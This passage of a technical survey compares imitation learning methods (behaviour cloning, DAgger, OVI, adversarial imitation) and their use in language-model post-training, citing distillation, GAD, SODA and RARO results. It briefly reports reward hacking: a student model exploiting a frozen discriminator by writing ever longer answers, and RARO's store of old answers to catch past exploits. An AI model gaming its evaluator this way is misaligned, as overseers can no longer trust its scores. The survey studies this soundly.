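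Offline learners cannot use the value function in this way. Suppose two actions have the same value and the expert always takes the first. The second leads to a state where only one of two further actions earns the single available point, and the expert would choose it. A learner that chooses actions only by their values takes the second action half the time and then has to guess, because the demonstrations never reach that state. It therefore loses a quarter of the reward on average, even with unlimited demonstrations. Viano and colleagues prove this limit for a broad group of value-based methods. They also show that, for any offline method, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states even when $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only two functions. An exception is when the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the learner's states well, a condition similar to the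 one in the Goldilocks regime.

The proof that a known reward can be insufficient also covers interactive experts. It uses two-step problems that all share the same reward. The reward identifies which states are rewarded but not which first action leads to them, so the learner has to discover that action separately for each starting state. Viano and colleagues note that this result also limits reward-matching methods, including GAIL. MB-AIL's guarantee is compatible with the result because it also assumes a small class of possible dynamics.

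The next table gives what is enough for efficient learning in general. The middle column describes AIL.

| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and rollouts | Interactive expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | not enough | not enough | not enough |
| Expert's value function | not enough | not settled by these results | enough (OVI) |
| Expert's policy | enough (BC) | enough | enough (DAgger) |

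OVI's guarantee would not cover the ice example, because the value of a fast step depends on the ice, which the small network cannot detect.

Viano and colleagues also tested OVI with progressively smaller networks on four simple control tasks, including Cartpole. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Offline methods learned from ten demonstrations and interactive methods from ten rollouts labelled by the expert, with each result averaged over 50 runs. BC and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline value-based method, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. So neither an interactive expert, as in DAgger, nor learning values, as in SPOIL, was enough on its own to match OVI.

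Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the version of OVI in these tests used one policy for all steps and also trained on states from the expert's episodes. The comparison included no adversarial method, so it does not show how much of OVI's lead over BC a small network could gain from rollouts alone.

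## Does the advantage carry over to language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a decision problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on examples of good responses, maximises the probability of each token in those examples given the text before it, so it is BC with the log loss.

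Text is a useful test because its dynamics are deterministic and already known. If a model writes "blue" after "The colour of the sky is", nobody needs a simulator to work out the next state. Rollouts reveal nothing new about the environment, so if AIL leads BC only because practice shows where actions lead, it should have no lead here. (This applies to single responses. A model that runs programs or talks to a user gets replies it cannot predict.)

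The theory of how one demonstration can be enough doesn't apply either. It assumes that good states mix, so a learner that avoids mistakes soon passes through states from the demonstration. In text, two different beginnings never lead to the same state, because the state contains everything written so far. If a prompt is missing from the data, a model answering it never reaches a recorded state, and matching state-action distributions exactly favours no answer over any other. Any advantage for AIL on new prompts must come from a discriminator that generalises from one text to another.

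On-policy distillation resembles AIL but uses more information. A student model writes responses, and a teacher model provides the probability it would have assigned to each token. The teacher is an interactive expert, as in DAgger, whereas AIL has only the teacher's finished responses, so a gain from distillation is not evidence for AIL.

| Method | Teacher's responses | Student's own responses | Teacher's probabilities for the student's responses |
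|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (BC) | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial training (AIL) | yes | yes | no |
| On-policy distillation | not needed | yes | yes |

### Teachers from the same model family

Zhang and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation helps when the student can represent its teacher. To make the teacher, they trained a copy of a small model by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correct answers. The original model was the student. The models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder DeepScaleR.

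On all three tasks, fine-tuning on the teacher's responses matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. Both methods also matched the teacher on Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training.

Fine-tuning did much worse with demonstrations from outside the model family. On Countdown these were the correct solutions from the data set, and on GSM8K they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. In both cases the student fell well short of its expert. During GSM8K training, the student also lost more than two points on a test of general knowledge, compared with at most half a point when the teacher came from its own family.

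The first result agrees with the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues, but it provides little evidence about small data sets, since the Countdown student trained on more than 50,000 responses. The teacher was also only a few hundred training steps away from the student, so the student could easily reach it as well as represent it. The second result shows that fine-tuning falls short, but it doesn't show that distillation does better, because Zhang and colleagues ran distillation in this comparison only with the same-family teacher. They cite other research for distillation's success with stronger teachers.

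### A one-step theory

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by misspecification. In their theory, a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a single action, so errors cannot compound. The expert may always be right and still be a poor source of examples if the student cannot produce most of its responses. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the student's class Π, and let

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^E(y\mid x)}.$$

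Any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations alone has an expected loss of at least order

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right)$$

on some problem, even when the expert and $\pi^*$ are both always right. In the problem that proves this, the expert usually gives a correct response that is beyond the student. Only with probability $1/C$ does it give the one correct response the student could learn. If $C$ is 1000, about one demonstration in a thousand is useful.

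Zhang and colleagues state this as a limit on offline learners, but it should also apply to AIL, because practice adds no information in a one-step problem and an adversarial learner has the same $N$ demonstrations. Only the expert's feedback on the student's own responses can remove the limit.

Such feedback doesn't always help. In distillation, the student maximises a score $f(\pi^E(y\mid x))$, for example the logarithm of the teacher's probability. Zhang and colleagues split this score into three parts:

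$$f\big(\pi^E(y\mid x)\big)=\alpha\,r(x,y)+h(x,y)+b(x).$$

The first part rises with the true reward $r$. The second, $h$, covers the teacher's other preferences, such as a preference for short answers. The third, $b$, depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice between answers. Suppose the student's average score is within ε of the best in its class, and its average $h$ exceeds that of $\pi^*$ by at most δ. Then the student's expected reward is at most $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below that of $\pi^*$. A teacher is therefore useful if its other preferences are weak or the student cannot act on them. For example, a preference for short answers does no harm if all the student's good answers are long.

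In one example, an action is a point in the plane and gets a reward if its vertical coordinate is positive. The expert aims at (−2, 2) and misses by random amounts. A student that must keep its horizontal aim at 0 comes closest to the expert by aiming at (0, 2), and gets the reward 97.7% of the time. A student that must aim at a point with equal coordinates comes closest at (0, 0) and gets the reward only half the time, although it would almost always get it by aiming further up the diagonal. BC with unlimited data would settle on the same two policies, so the example shows when misspecification is harmful, not what interaction adds.

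Zhang and colleagues also distilled two teachers of equal size into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. Its average score on two competition maths tests rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and to 27.1% with the other. Their estimate of $(\varepsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ was smaller for the teacher that produced the larger gain, as the theory predicts. They calculated it from checkpoints saved during the same training runs, so it explains the difference only after the fact.

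### Is judging text simpler than writing it?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, study a related puzzle in learning from preferences, where a judge has picked the better of two responses. Developers can train a policy directly on these pairs, or first learn a reward from them and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on its own responses. The two-stage method usually works better, even though the learned reward cannot contain more information than the preferences.

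They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of responses under the candidate policies. A similar result holds for demonstrations. The SPIN method trains a model to prefer the expert's response to one of its own. In a linear version of SPIN, the average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning, because the term involving the model's own responses averages to zero.

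In practice there was a gap. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The offline version used the original pairs. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a learned reward, and trained on the best and the worst. With the same optimiser and the same human preferences, the online version won about 10 to 12 percentage points more comparisons. They then examined several possible reasons:

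| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of posts for online training | Almost no improvement |
| Rewards can make use of more varied data | Take all training summaries from one policy | Online training still helped |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point | Use the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
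| Rewards generalise better to unfamiliar text | Compare them with rewards built from a policy's log-probabilities | They did, but were also more accurate on familiar text, which needs its own explanation |

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Unlike the bounds that compare $\log|R|$ with $\log|\Pi|$, this explanation does not require the reward class to be smaller than the policy class. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

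The explanation also predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. Anyone who knew the reference well enough to calculate this score could write it out. Online training brought no gain in this test.

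Both results have other possible causes. Two-word summaries shorten the episode and leave less room for improvement, and a ROUGE-L reward may be hard to learn for posts whose references the model has never seen. The main gap also stayed about the same at every data size tested, although the proposed explanation implies that it should vanish with unlimited data. For AIL, the evidence is indirect because preference pairs, unlike demonstrations, include a bad example.

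### Adversarial training on text

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) applied GAIL to language models in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and IQLearn, which matches the expert's state-action distribution without a discriminator. Their version of IQLearn can learn from recordings alone. Its objective is BC's log loss plus a penalty that links the probability of each token to the estimated value of the text before and after it.

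On summarisation and maths problems, GAIL and IQLearn were slightly more accurate than fine-tuning, and IQLearn's responses were clearly more varied. The gains were larger on small data sets and long responses, as one would expect if errors compound. Adding the model's own responses to IQLearn's training increased variety but improved accuracy very little. Wulfmeier and colleagues' explanation is that a model generating text cannot delete a wrong token, so practice cannot teach it to return to the expert's path. GAIL also had to start from a fine-tuned model on one family of models and was very difficult to stabilise on another. Including sampling, each GAIL update took roughly three to six times as long as a fine-tuning update, partly because its batches were larger.

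*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), on chat. Despite its name, GAD is a form of AIL, because the student sees only the teacher's text. The discriminator is a second language model that scores whole responses and learns to rank the teacher's above the student's. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts. GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own answers, and the teacher scored 51.7.

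| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also won on three sets of prompts from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. In almost all comparisons by human judges, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

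However, GAD's advantage does not seem to come from matching the teacher's distribution more closely. The largest student wrote 439 tokens per answer after GAD and 319 after fine-tuning, while the teacher wrote 329. The fine-tuned student's answers also shared more short phrases with the teacher's than the GAD student's did. Some of GAD's lead may come from its longer answers, since the instructions to GPT-4o listed "level of detail" as a criterion.

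The discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1300 tokens. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, no better than with fine-tuning. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

A faster method may achieve the same on chat. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the student answer every prompt once before any training. They then fine-tuned it briefly and applied DPO, with the teacher's answer as the preferred response and the student's old answer as the rejected one. SODA matched or beat earlier methods, including GAD, in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. It trained ten times faster than GAD and used 27% less peak memory. The student's own responses still seem to help, but one fixed batch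 is enough, without a discriminator or new responses during training.

### When demonstrations leave out the reasoning

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports the largest leads for AIL on text. Its demonstrations contain questions and expert answers but not the reasoning behind them. In its method, RARO, a model reasons in writing before it answers. A critic then compares the model's answer with the expert's and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model plays both roles and learns both by reinforcement learning.

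| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

DeepMath is a set of varied maths problems. GPT-5 judged the poems. The repeated DPO in the table resembles SODA's method, except that the student writes new answers in each of three rounds. On Countdown it did no better than fine-tuning, and on DeepMath it did worse, so SODA's success on chat may not extend to reasoning.

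The results partly fit the idea that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. At 1.5 billion parameters, RARO scored 13.7 points higher than fine-tuning on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy, and 5.6 points higher on DeepMath, where checking can mean solving the problem again. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the critic always has the expert's answer to compare against.

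RARO's lead also depends on several additions to the basic adversarial game. On DeepMath, the smallest model scored 41.3% with RARO and 35.7% with fine-tuning. RARO's score fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers, which helps the critic keep detecting exploits the policy used earlier, and to 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning. On poetry, RARO's performance rose and fell during training. Cai and colleagues also found that RARO needed more training steps on Countdown than reinforcement learning with a checker.

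Much of RARO's lead over fine-tuning probably comes from the lack of reasoning in the expert's examples. Fine-tuning on them teaches the model to give the answer directly. Cloning the expert properly would require summing the probability of the answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is infeasible. RARO doesn't need this sum because its critic scores only the answer, so the model can learn any reasoning that works. On Countdown, fine-tuning scored 40.7% regardless of how many tokens the model could use, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4096.

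Zhang and colleagues' results on Countdown also fit this explanation. The student matched the teacher when fine-tuned on demonstrations containing the teacher's written reasoning, but fell short when fine-tuned on the data set's solutions. They attribute the shortfall to the student's inability to represent the policy behind those solutions, but solutions that leave out the search for an answer would also cause it.

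Other methods do use the expert's reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward from complete expert reasoning, then uses it to train the model, rank its answers and locate errors. *rePIRL* (2026) also learns rewards for individual steps, on the grounds that reasoning is a multi-step problem, unlike the single choice in Zhang and colleagues' theory. To find out how much of RARO's lead comes from adversarial training itself, researchers would have to compare RARO with fine-tuning on demonstrations that include the reasoning.
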